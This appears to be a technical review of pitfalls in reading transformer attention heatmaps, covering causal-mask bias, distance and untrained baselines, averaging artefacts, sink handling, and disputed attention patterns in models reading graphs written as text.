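| Items in the list | GPT 5.4: number / letter | GPT 5.5: number / letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7: number / letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 / 96 | 55 / 87 | 40 / 92 |
| 32 | 45 / 99 | 23 / 96 | 15 / 88 |
| 100 | 8 / 85 | 7 / 66 | 6 / 86 |
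| 300 | 6 / 40 | 4 / 50 | 5 / 80 |

This is weaker evidence about attention heads, because nobody measured the heads in these models. The team also kept only models that scored at least 85% on a short version of the letter task, which favours that task in the comparison. Counting back through a long list may also be hard for other reasons, such as how the model splits the list into tokens.

These results are compatible with strong previous-token lines in long texts, which Cheng's team found at offset 1 in prompts of 6,000 tokens. The positional construction has to reach any requested position using one frequency, while a previous-token head needs only one offset and can combine many frequencies.

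### Limits of changing the input

Random and shuffled texts are unlike ordinary training data, so a head may behave differently on them. Olsson and colleagues report that some heads that matched prefixes in real text got unusually low scores on test sequences without a start token. The missing sink may have disturbed them, but the team doesn't give a cause. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that in SpiritLM, which handles both speech and text, much the same heads matched prefixes in random text, random speech and mixtures of the two. They matched more strongly on some types of input than on others, so a low score on one type can understate how strongly a head matches prefixes.

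A high prefix-matching score can also understate what a head does. One head that Olsson's team examined scored 0.94 on random tokens, a test that measures only how well it matches identical tokens. On lists of labeled word pairs, the same head could also find earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal, when the words were different. About 65% of its attention at the relevant tokens went to correct examples.

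Heads may also behave differently on different inputs. When Urrutia's team asked Gemma about a person near the start of the list, symbolic behaviour dominated, but positional behaviour gradually came to dominate as the question moved to people near the end. Only the requested name and its place in the list had changed. It is therefore safer to call a head positional on a particular kind of input than to call it positional in general.

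Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, measured how stable the shapes of attention matrices are in GPT-2 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The method labels each matrix with the best-fitting of nine shapes. Over 20 Wikipedia passages, heads with a sink shape kept their most common label 96% to 99% of the time, compared with 64% to 74% for other heads. Some label changes may be between similar shapes, such as a wide band and a block, so a change doesn't necessarily mean that a head has switched from following positions to following tokens.

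If the layout never varies, position and structure can't be separated. Suppose every training text repeats a block of six tokens. A head fixed at offset 5 and an induction head then have the same attention pattern on the repeated part of every text and help the model equally there. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) finds that the variety of distances in the training data affects whether a model learns a positional shortcut or an induction head.

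Researchers can still test the finished model with a block of seven. If the line stays at offset 5, the head follows positions, and if it moves to offset 6, the head follows content. But a line that stays at offset 5 may still reflect a true relation in the original texts, as in the hidden graphs that Nichani's team studied. When the order of the data can vary, as with the edges of a graph written as text, shuffling it can separate the two explanations without changing the relations.

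## Whether a pattern exceeds what masks, distance and averaging produce

Rearranging a text can show whether a line follows tokens or positions, but some patterns in a heatmap reflect neither. A head with no preference for any token still has an uneven attention matrix, because the causal mask gives each row a different number of tokens to divide its weight among. Ordinary word order and the analyst's averaging also produce patterns. A pattern is evidence of anything else only if it is stronger than the mask, word order and averaging would make it.

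### What an indifferent head looks like under a causal mask

If all logits are equal, token i divides its weight evenly over itself and the i − 1 tokens before it, so every available token gets 1/i. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses this matrix as a model of attention before training. In a text of n tokens, column j then has the average

$$\bar A_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac1i$$

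With ten tokens, the first column averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.29, and the last column averages 0.01:

| Position of the token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten rows | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average over rows that can attend to it | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Weight in the last row | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When attention is averaged over all rows, the first of ten tokens seems to get 29 times as much as the last, although the head weights all visible tokens equally. Much of the gap disappears if each token's average leaves out the rows in which the mask hides that token. The rest comes from the early rows, where attention is split among few tokens, so each weight is large. In the last row, where all ten tokens are visible, the first and last tokens get equal weight.

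The entries on the main diagonal are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so they also average 0.29. The average falls to 0.21 at offset 1 and 0.13 at offset 5. On a short text, a head that attends uniformly therefore appears to favour the first token, the current token and the tokens just before it.

On a text of nine tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens the mask allows gives the first token an average weight of 0.31, enough to pass the 0.3 threshold that Gu's team used for sinks. Their texts had 64 tokens, which lowers that average to 0.07, so the mask can't explain their counts.

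Multiplying each weight by i, the number of tokens available in that row, corrects the tilt that the causal mask creates. A head that spreads its attention evenly then scores 1 everywhere, and a value of 4 means four times an even share. BERT has no causal mask, so an even share is 1/n in every row of an n-token input and the tilt doesn't arise.

### How the tilt grows with depth

Stacking layers strengthens the tilt toward early tokens. Suppose every head attends equally to all the positions it can see and there are no residual connections. In the second layer, the tenth token takes a tenth of its content from each of the first ten positions, which already include content from earlier tokens. The first token's share is then 0.29, the same sum as the column average above. After three layers it is 0.51. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*,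 prove that without residual connections this share approaches 1 as layers are added, regardless of the text, as long as the weight matrices stay bounded.

Trained models don't collapse onto the first token in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this mainly to residual connections. They estimated the strength of these connections in each layer and predicted how much each input token influences the last position. Over 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the model without residual connections.

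Chowdhury found the combined effect in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Over 2,048 tokens, influence on the last position was high at both ends of the text and low in the middle. Removing RoPE barely changed this pattern. Chowdhury concludes that attention sinks are "forced by geometry" before training makes use of them.

The causal mask alone accounts for a stripe that fades towards the bottom of the attention matrix, but not for one that stays bright. Influence accumulates over layers, but an attention matrix describes only one layer, and in an untrained model each of its rows is roughly flat. A head that puts 0.9 of row 500 on the first token needs trained queries and keys. The small models that Gu's team trained had no sinks for the first 1,000 steps.

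### Why the first token stands out

The mask also affects what the first token's vector contains. Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that no other token contributes to this vector, although every later token can attend to it.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes how causal attention works as a running average before training. If the values are independent and each has variance σ², the average of the first i values has variance σ²/i, so the attention output at position 100 has a hundredth of the variance of the output at position 1. The first token is therefore an outlier before training begins, and the paper hypothesises that this is why the model learns to single it out.

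*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) tests the idea with two interventions. One changes the mask so that a later token k can attend only to itself, as the first token does. The other leaves the mask unchanged and moves token k's attention output further from the average value vector. Increasing this distance consistently turned token k into a dominant sink.

The account also fits the finding that sinks disappear in Llama and Mistral models when a text repeats a single token, since nothing then distinguishes the first token from the rest. A sink's location is therefore partly an artefact of the mask, even if a head then uses the sink to suppress its own output.

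### What distance alone would score

A head can also seem to follow grammar because related words tend to stand at typical distances from each other. Htut, Phang and colleagues measured how much of a head's apparent success this explains in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019). They tested BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have 384 heads each, on English sentences annotated with grammatical links. Like Clark and colleagues, for each word they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. They counted the prediction as correct if the two words were linked, whichever was the grammatical parent.

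For each relation, they report the best of the 384 heads and a distance baseline that uses the most common offset. They also ran the same search on a BERT-large with random weights. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Relation | Best BERT head | Distance baseline | Best untrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
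| Adjective and noun | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Subject and verb | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adverbial clause and main verb | 26.6 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

A rule based only on an adjective's usual position is right 78.7% of the time. BERT's head improves on the positional rule by only 5 points for adjectives, compared with 20 for subjects, although BERT's raw accuracy is much higher for adjectives. Clark and colleagues likewise found many relations for which BERT's heads were only slightly better than a fixed offset.

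For each head, Htut and colleagues also built the complete tree whose links had the highest total attention weight. In most cases, the best trees were slightly better than a right-branching tree. Even this small lead overstates BERT's performance, because the method started from the true root of each sentence. Some heads specialise in one relation, but they found none that parses whole sentences.

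Small samples can also make differences look larger than they are. After fine-tuning on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best score for clausal subjects, a rare relation, rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. Every score for that relation is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the data contained only 27 examples and that the gain was four more correct predictions.

### Why untrained weights are a second baseline

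Choosing the best of 384 heads raises the score even if every head predicts at random. Running the same search on an untrained model with the same architecture controls for this, and for anything the tokenizer or scoring method contributes.

Adverbial clauses have no typical distance from the main verb, so the fixed-offset rule scores only 10.2% on them, below the best untrained head at 13.3%. On the other relations in the table, the offset rule scores far higher than the best untrained head. A head that always attends to the previous token would easily beat an untrained model on adjectives without using any grammar, so a head must beat the higher of the two baselines to support a claim about grammar.

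Analyzing untrained weights also helps determine how much of a diagonal line comes from the architecture. Chowdhury shows that RoPE doesn't change the expected attention weights when the queries and keys are random, because a random vector is still equally likely to point in any direction after rotation. An untrained RoPE head therefore has no preferred offset on average, so the strong lines that Cheng's team found on random text must depend on training.

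Vig and colleagues used a different control for their protein heads: they compared the model with a copy whose attention weights had been randomly shuffled. The comparison shows that high weights fall on contacts more often than they would by chance. But shuffling also removes any preference for particular distances, so a stricter control would swap weights only between pairs at the same offset.

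### Two corrections from protein maps

Researchers who predict protein contacts from attention remove some of these background patterns before scoring a head. In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) applied two such corrections to attention from ESM-1b, a protein model with 660 heads. Their regression used 102 of the heads. They fitted it on 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842 others.

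One correction is to exclude pairs fewer than six positions apart when fitting the regression, because neighbouring residues are close in space anyway. One ESM-1b head was strongly associated with contacts three to five positions apart but counted heavily against contacts at long range. Rao's team also report separate results for pairs 6 to 11, 12 to 23, and 24 or more positions apart, so a failure at long range is visible even when the short-range results are good.

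The other is average product correction, which removes stripes. It subtracts from each entry the value one would expect from its row and column alone:

$$F^{\text{APC}}_{ij}=F_{ij}-\frac{F_{i\cdot}\,F_{\cdot j}}{F_{\cdot\cdot}}$$

F_i· is the sum of row i, F_·j is the sum of column j, and F_·· is the sum of the whole matrix. In a pure stripe, every row has the same weights, so the matrix is an outer product with entries F_ij = a_i b_j. Let α be the sum of all a_i and β the sum of all b_j. The row sum is a_iβ, the column sum is αb_j and the total is αβ, so

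$$a_ib_j-\frac{(a_i\beta)(\alpha b_j)}{\alpha\beta}=0$$

The correction removes the stripe completely but barely changes a main diagonal. For a diagonal of ten ones, every row and column sums to 1 and the total is 10, so the correction subtracts 0.1 everywhere. This leaves 0.9 on the diagonal and −0.1 elsewhere.

The correction removes less of a sink if the map is made symmetric first. Rao's team did this by combining each map with its mirror image, which turns a bright column into a bright column plus a bright row, and this pattern is no longer an outer product. Suppose all 100 tokens of a text attend only to the first. Averaging the matrix with its mirror image gives each pair of the first token and another token a value of 0.5, and the correction lowers this only to about 0.25. The correction still removes mild stripes almost completely, but it leaves about half of an extreme sink unless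 the analyst applies it before making the map symmetric or drops the sink token.

A causal mask causes a further problem, because the zeros above the diagonal mean that even a head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens isn't an outer product. Each row sums to 1, so the correction subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column. With ten tokens, the last row changes from 0.1 throughout to values running from −0.19 for the first token to 0.09 for the tenth, and attention appears to be biased towards recent tokens. Dividing each entry in row i by the even share, 1/i, avoids this. Symmetrising a causal map is harmless by itself, since it only halves the entries in the filled triangle and, as Thorstenson notes of a similar map, leaves their ranking unchanged.

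Neither correction removes every false line. In CTCF, a protein with repeated segments, ESM-1b predicted a band of contacts about 30 positions off the diagonal that the folded structure doesn't contain. The band is too far from the diagonal for the distance rule to exclude, and it isn't the shape that the stripe correction removes. A contact that looks like an error can also be real. In another protein, the model predicted contacts that are missing from the map of a single chain but occur where two copies of the protein join.

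### Averages that match no head

Many published heatmaps average over heads or layers, and the result can describe no head in the model. Take the sixth row of three heads that attend to the first token, to the token two places back and to the previous token:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | **0.90** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
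| Head B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Head C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The average over heads looks like one head that divides its attention among three tokens, although no head gives any token a weight near 0.31. Averaging over texts has a similar effect. If a head's line is at offset 3 in one text and offset 5 in another, the average shows two faint lines, although neither text has both.

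Averaging can help when the heads have the same function. For a protein of L residues, Rao's team took the L highest-scoring pairs among those at least 24 positions apart and measured the share that were true contacts. In ESM-1b, the share was 29.3% for the best head and 38.5% for a plain average of the best ten. But the team had selected those ten for their weight in the contact regression, so the gain is little evidence that averaging all heads would help.

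### How far counts of inactive heads depend on the definition

Counting sink, slash or inactive heads requires a threshold. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of labelling a head inactive in 14 models. One uses the average weight on the first token, as Gu's team did. Others use how concentrated the attention is, the lengths of the value vectors, or the length of the head's output. To test the labels, they set the labelled heads' output to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

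The table shows the percentage of heads they could switch off while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original:

| Model | First-token weight | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34 | 8.05 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42 | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
| Average of 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

The last column has an advantage because it takes the best of eleven scores for each model after the results are known. Still, the average length of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best score in eight models and among the top three in 13. This supports the objection that attention weights leave out the values.

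Gu's team found a sink in 99% of the heads of Llama3-8B. But in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 8.56% of heads, chosen by first-token weight, before accuracy fell. Both results can be right, since a head may attend mostly to the sink for most tokens and still do something useful for a few.

Different definitions also select different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team set each score to label about 10% of heads. Apart from a rescaled version of first-token weight, every score shared less than 19% of its selected heads with first-token weight. Random selection would give an overlap of about 10%.

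Even a single definition gives results that vary between datasets. Labelling 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model by first-token weight required a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, but 0.109 and 0.265 on two commonsense tests, WinoGrande and PIQA. The labelled heads were concentrated in late layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. When heads were labelled by the length of their output vectors instead, the thresholds varied much less, from 0.435 to 0.473.

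Prompt length may explain part of this. The PIQA prompts were probably much shorter, because they had no worked examples while the others had five. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens the mask allows gives the first token an average weight of 0.11 in a 40-token prompt, but only 0.01 in a 600-token prompt.

### Sink tokens, colour scales and split words

Analysts often leave sink tokens out of a heatmap because they make everything else look dark. If they then rescale each row to sum to one, a trace of attention can look like a strong pattern. Suppose a row has weights of 0.96 on the start token, 0.03 on the previous token and 0.005 on each of two others. Without the start token, the rescaled weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the heatmap shows a bright previous-token line for a head that was almost inactive.

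Htut's team also dropped BERT's special tokens, but they only looked for the largest remaining weight, so rescaling would have made no difference. A head could therefore score well on words to which it gave almost no attention. Vig's team excluded the special tokens but counted only weights above 0.3. In the example, the previous token's weight of 0.03 is too low to count, but rescaling would raise it to 0.75.

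The colour scale also affects which patterns are visible. A weight of 0.01 is nearly black on a linear scale but halfway to the brightest colour on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1. The logarithm of a weight is the logit minus a constant for its row, so a logarithmic plot shows which tokens the logits favour, while a linear plot shows how the head divides its weight. The faint distant lines that Cheng's team measured are easy to see on a logarithmic scale, although most of them account for less than 1% of the attention.

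Shrinking a large matrix to fit the screen can add or remove lines. If a program draws only every sixth row and column of a 6,000-token matrix, only offsets that are multiples of six remain, so a perfect previous-token line disappears and a line at offset 6 moves next to the main diagonal. Averaging each six-by-six block keeps a one-token-wide line but reduces its brightness to a sixth or less.

Tokenizers also complicate offsets by splitting words into pieces. A head that attends to the start of the previous word has an offset of 3 after a three-piece word and 1 after an unsplit word, so its diagonal line has steps. Htut's team merged the pieces by summing their attention weights. Summing suits questions about words, but a head that attends equally to every token then gives a three-piece word three times the weight of a one-piece word. Long and rare words therefore receive more attention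 only because they are split into more pieces.

### Chosen examples

With 384 heads and a test that passes 5% of heads by chance, about 19 will pass even if none does anything of interest. Vig's team adjusted their significance tests for the number of heads and left out heads with fewer than 100 weights above the threshold, because those heads could score high by luck.

The choice of texts can matter as much as the choice of heads. When Rao's team fitted their regression to a single protein, long-range precision had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across different choices of protein. With 20 proteins, the standard deviation fell to 0.3 points. A single striking heatmap is like the regression fitted to one protein, and readers usually can't tell how many others the researchers looked at before choosing it.

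### A checklist

The cheapest checks come first, and an analyst can stop as soon as one of them accounts for the pattern.

1. Note the mask, the position embedding, the order of the tokens and how the tokenizer splits words. Work out which offsets the layout alone would favour.
2. Plot individual heads on individual texts at full resolution, with the sink tokens included, on both a linear and a logarithmic scale.
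3. Divide each weight by an even share, which is 1/i with a causal mask and 1/n without one. See whether the pattern persists in the late rows.
4. Measure how much weight goes to sink tokens. If the final figure leaves them out, state that amount and whether the rows were rescaled.
5. Compute the average weight at each offset, and compare any claimed relation with the best fixed-offset rule. Repeat the comparison without nearby pairs.
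6. Run the same search over an untrained model with the same number of heads.
7. Choose heads and thresholds on one set of texts and test them on another, with several prompt lengths. Report how the count changes when the threshold moves.
8. Change the input so that position and content come apart, with random tokens, moved blocks or repeats of a new length.
9. Measure the head's output as well as its weights, then replace the pattern with even attention and see whether the model's predictions change.

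## Graphs written as text, a disputed test case

These checks are easier with graphs than with English. Linguists have to decide which words in a sentence are related, and moving the words usually changes the relations. A graph comes with an exact list of its edges, which can be written in many orders. For example, "(0,1) (0,3) (2,3)" describes the same graph as "(2,3) (0,1) (0,3)". A line that follows graph adjacency should therefore keep connecting the same nodes when the order changes.

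Two teams have looked for the graph in attention matrices and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, found an off-diagonal line that they could not explain, and concluded that language models make little use of a graph's connections. (This is not the Guan whose team clustered BERT's heads.) Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SLASH the Sink*, found a sawtooth pattern and concluded that language models rebuild the graph internally.

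### The "Skewed Line Sink"

Guan's team studied Llama 2 7B on node classification, for example deciding which branch of computer science a Wikipedia article belongs to, given the articles it links to. They followed the design in *LLaGA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which turns each node's text into one vector and uses a small trained network to convert that vector into one the language model can read as a single token. Each prompt contains a 73-node tree made up of the central node to be classified, eight of its neighbours (the first-order nodes) and eight neighbours of each of those (the 64 second-order nodes).

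They plotted the attention between nodes, averaged over heads and layers, and saw an ordinary attention sink and a bright line away from the main diagonal, which they named the "Skewed Line Sink". They distinguished this line from simple adjacency, in which each token attends to the one beside it, and described it as specific to graph data.

That last claim seems too strong. Image generators have lines one row of patches below the diagonal, and ordinary language models have lines at several offsets even on random tokens. Any input with a regular layout could produce such a line. In LLaGA, training changes only the small network that converts the nodes, not the language model. If Guan's team kept that arrangement, the heads already attended more to tokens at certain distances before they processed any graph.

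### What the layout predicts

The tree's layout determines what attention along its edges would look like. The arithmetic here is an inference from the layout, not a result from either paper. Chen and colleagues write the tree in level order: the centre, then all its neighbours, then the neighbours' neighbours, one family after another. Give the centre position 0 and the first-order nodes positions 1 to 8. Child c of first-order node p then has position 8p + c, which is 7p + c tokens after its parent:

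| First-order node | Positions of its children | Distance from child to parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 16 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 17 to 24 | 15 to 22 |
| 3 | 25 to 32 | 22 to 29 |
| 8 | 65 to 72 | 57 to 64 |

If every child attended to its parent, the heatmap would have a vertical run of eight bright entries in each of columns 1 to 8. Each run starts one row below the end of the previous one, so the runs form a staircase that drops eight rows per column. On a small or blurred heatmap, the staircase could look like a steep straight line.

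A line parallel to the main diagonal, by contrast, links tokens a fixed distance apart. In the block of the matrix where the children of node p attend to the eight first-order nodes, such a line connects child 1 to node 1, child 2 to node 2 and so on, always 8p tokens back. Only one of those eight pairs is a child and its parent.

If the line runs through the whole matrix at offset 8, it has 65 entries, two of which are edges of the tree. No other offset contains more than two of the tree's 72 edges, so, unlike in English, a head that attends at a fixed distance is hard to mistake for one that follows the relations in the data.

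Guan and colleagues never state the order of their nodes, so the arithmetic needs checking against other details. The caption of their heatmap fits level order. But they also mention first-order nodes and "their surrounding second-order nodes", and some plots group the nodes as (1+8)*2, which fits an order where each parent is listed next to its children.

In that second order, parent p has position 9p − 8 and its children occupy the next eight places. Attention from the children to their parent again produces vertical runs of eight, now directly below the main diagonal. A parallel line at offset 9 would connect each node to the node in the same place in the previous family. Under either order, attention along the graph's edges produces vertical runs, and a line parallel to the diagonal marks a fixed distance between positions.

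Slope is therefore the most important property of the "Skewed Line Sink". Guan's team call the pattern "diagonal", which suggests the parallel kind, but they did not measure its slope or offset.

### Other causes of the line

The simplest explanation is that Llama 2 uses RoPE, which produces lines at fixed offsets when queries and keys are nearly the same for all tokens. The same small network produces all the node tokens, so they may well be unusually similar.

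Repeated nodes could also produce part of a line. Chen and colleagues give an example with three places per family, where the centre node A is linked to B, C and D. The sequence is A B C D, then A G [pad] for B's neighbours, A [pad] [pad] for C's and A E F for D's. A appears in each neighbour's family because the links go both ways. These later copies are three tokens apart, so a head that attends to the previous copy of the same token makes a row of dots at offset 3. With eight places per family, the dots would be at offset 8, as they would be for a head that attends eight tokens back. But the neighbours are sampled at random, so the centre won't always be in the same place within a family.

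The [pad] placeholders fill the gaps when a node has too few neighbours, and Guan's team also padded their prompts to a fixed length. Every placeholder has the same empty content, and its children are also placeholders. However, LLaGA attaches a code to each token for its place in the tree (a Laplacian embedding, computed once from the tree's shape). A head could use this code to match corresponding places in different families. It would then be following content, but that content would describe the template rather than the particular graph.

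The best evidence that placeholders matter comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Graph Tokens Sink*. They studied LLaGA with ten places per family and looked for graph tokens with extremely large values in a few components, which often go together with attention sinks. The two most extreme tokens were always placeholders, while the central node never qualified. They then removed or moved tokens and measured accuracy (in percent) on three collections of research papers:

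| Change | Arxiv | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 88.4 | 94.6 |
| Remove the two most extreme tokens | 77.0 | 88.0 | 95.0 |
| Remove two random other tokens | 74.4 | 80.5 | 89.2 |
| Swap two extreme tokens with two others | 76.6 | 87.7 | 94.1 |

The extreme placeholders contribute almost nothing to the answer. They also received more attention when the prompt contained fewer real nodes, as expected if heads use them to absorb unneeded weight. However, Zhang's team plotted attention from the question to the graph and saw vertical bands. Placeholders are therefore a good explanation for the ordinary sinks in Guan's heatmaps, but only a possible one for the sloping line.

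Averaging across heads is another difficulty, because the pattern of a head with a line at offset 8 and that of a head that matches repeated nodes would merge into a single line.

Guan's team did not run the tests that could separate these causes:

- Sample seven neighbours instead of eight. A line at offset 8 should stay there if it depends on distance alone, and move to 7 if it depends on the layout.
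- Write the same tree in level order and then family by family, and see which nodes the line connects.
- Use trees without repeated nodes or placeholders.
- Plot individual heads.
- Replace the nodes with random ones, as Cheng's team did with words.

### Scrambled connections

What Guan and colleagues did test is whether the model needs the connections. They scrambled the tree at four levels. At level I, pairs of first-order nodes swap all their children. At level II, they exchange random numbers of children. Level III shuffles first-order and second-order nodes, so a distant node can become a direct neighbour, and level IV also brings in unrelated nodes. The table shows classification accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs:

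| Dataset | Intact | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 78.6 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 83.7 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Amazon-Ratings (products) | 44.9 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.1 |
| Roman-Empire (words of an article) | 80.9 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 62.9 | 57.8 |

On WikiCS and PubMed, it made no difference which neighbour a second-order node belonged to. Guan's team conclude that the model doesn't use the connections effectively. They report that graph neural networks, in which each node takes information only from its neighbours, kept getting worse as the scrambling increased.

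Levels I and II are mild, though, because they keep every node in the prompt and at the same number of steps from the centre. A model that only distinguishes direct neighbours from more distant nodes would lose nothing. On three of the four datasets, level III lowered accuracy much more than level II did (by 16 points on Roman-Empire), so the model seems to use that distinction. The fall to 57.8% at level IV is weaker evidence about connections, because unrelated nodes also add misleading content.

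Guan and colleagues say the model behaved ideally only on Roman-Empire. Amazon-Ratings is arguably more interesting because accuracy fell by 5 points at the mildest level and hardly changed after that, as one would expect if the useful information lay in which second-order nodes belong to which neighbour. Guan and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

Accuracy may change so little partly because the model can often classify a node from its own content. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, asked LLaGA for the least probable category instead of the right one. LLaGA still gave its original answer for about 97% of the nodes it had previously classified correctly. A model that depends this little on the question may also have learned to map node content fairly directly to a category.

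Guan's team also measured how much attention each position gets from the other nodes. They argue that the central node should ideally get the most, and that attention should fall with each step away from it. Instead, attention was often U-shaped and rose sharply for the last nodes. The averaging could explain this rise if each node's average includes only the tokens that can attend to it. The average for the last nodes would then consist mainly of attention over very short distances, which tends to be strong in any text.

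The ideal is also open to question. In LLaGA's order the central node comes first, so the causal mask prevents it from attending to any of its neighbours. The model therefore has to gather information later, at the tokens of the question, rather than at the central node as a graph neural network does. Guan and colleagues found that the attention from text to nodes was much closer to their ideal, with first-order nodes getting more than second-order ones. Given the mask, this attention may matter most.

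A graph model can perform well without attention that resembles the graph. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El et al. (2025) let every node in a graph transformer attend to any other. The attention patterns these models learned tended not to correlate with the input graph, and different designs achieved similar accuracy with different patterns.

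### Restricting which nodes can see each other

Guan's team then varied the attention window, the range of nodes each node can attend to, which they call the Global Linkage Horizon. At one extreme, a node can attend to every node it could in an ordinary language model. At the other, it can attend only to nodes it is linked to, as in a graph neural network.

The best results came from intermediate windows, which include some but not all of the nodes beyond the direct links. A model trained with a narrow window could keep its advantage when later run with a wider one, so the restricted windows are needed only for training.

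The result suggests that the model benefits when the mask supplies the connections, and therefore that it doesn't fully extract them by itself. It provides little evidence about the line. A narrow window removes distant nodes as well as unrelated ones, and Guan and colleagues didn't compare it with a window of the same size around randomly chosen nodes.

### The sawtooth

Liu and colleagues wrote graphs as ordinary text, with each edge as a pair of numbers. They used language models with no training on graphs, mainly from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Before looking at the attention matrices, they grouped the edges by their first node, so (0,1) (2,3) (0,3) became (0,1) (0,3) (2,3). In some heads in the middle layers, they saw a row of triangles along the main diagonal, like saw teeth, next to the usual bright first column.

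They compare this pattern with a target matrix, which they call the token-level adjacency matrix. It contains a 1 for two tokens if both belong to edges with the same first node. For the three edges above, leaving out brackets and commas, the target is:

| | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1** | | | | | |
| 1 | **1** | **1** | | | | |
| 0 | **1** | **1** | **1** | | | |
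| 3 | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | | |
| 2 | | | | | **1** | |
| 3 | | | | | **1** | **1** |

The target relates tokens in the same group of the edge list, and the grouping puts these tokens next to each other. This differs from graph adjacency in the usual sense. The target relates node 1 to node 3, which have no edge between them, because both are neighbours of 0. It doesn't relate the two mentions of node 3, although a model has to connect them to discover that a path leads from 0 to 2.

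A head can therefore score well from sequence adjacency alone. Suppose a node has four edges of five tokens each, counting brackets and the comma, which makes a group of 20 tokens. A head that attends evenly to the current token and the nine before it, based only on position, has 200 entries in those 20 rows. Of these, 155 fall inside the target and cover 74% of its 210 entries in that group.

Liu's team noticed part of this problem, reporting that a simple comparison with the target can give a high score to a head with large weights mainly on the diagonal. Their method keeps only as many of the largest weights in each matrix as the target has entries, then fills small gaps as one would in an image. It scores the result on how well it covers the target and how little falls outside. This should reject a thin diagonal but could still accept a broad band like the one in the example.

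The edges of the teeth would be more informative, because a head that attends by distance continues past the start of a group, while a head that follows the groups stops there. One could check this by comparing attention to two tokens at the same distance, one inside the group and one just outside it. Even a sharp stop would require little knowledge of the graph, since a head could find the group by matching the repeated first number.

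### Taking weight from the sink

According to Liu and colleagues, the attention sink drowns out the sawtooth, so they move some of the sink's weight to the other tokens. For a sink at position 0 and a factor γ between 0 and 1, the new weights are

$$A'_{i0}=\gamma A_{i0},\qquad A'_{ij}=A_{ij}\left(1+\frac{(1-\gamma)A_{i0}}{1-A_{i0}}\right)\quad\text{for } j>0$$

If the sink has a weight of 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the sink's weight drops to 0.4 and every other weight triples. Two tokens with weights of 0.15 and 0.05 now have 0.45 and 0.15. Their ratio stays the same whether or not an edge joins them to the attending token, because the formula doesn't use the graph.

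The theory behind it is similarly general. Liu's team treat a head's output as a mixture of the sink's value and a "topological" part. If the sink has the same weight λ for two tokens, the difference between their outputs is multiplied by 1 − λ. The new weights then multiply that difference by (1 − γλ)/(1 − λ), which is 3 in the example. This is correct, but it would hold for any text, because the "topological" part is everything in the output except the sink's contribution.

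The derivation also leaves out tokens outside the target, which receive 10% to 11% of the attention weight in Llama-3.1-8B and 17% to 22% in Qwen3-8B. When Liu's team removed attention to those tokens from Qwen3-8B, its accuracy at detecting cycles fell from 90.5% to 83.8%, so the model evidently uses some information outside the sawtooth.

The method, called SLASH, improved the average accuracy of all five general-purpose models on nine graph tasks:

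| Model | Unchanged (%) | With SLASH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.2 | 29.8 |

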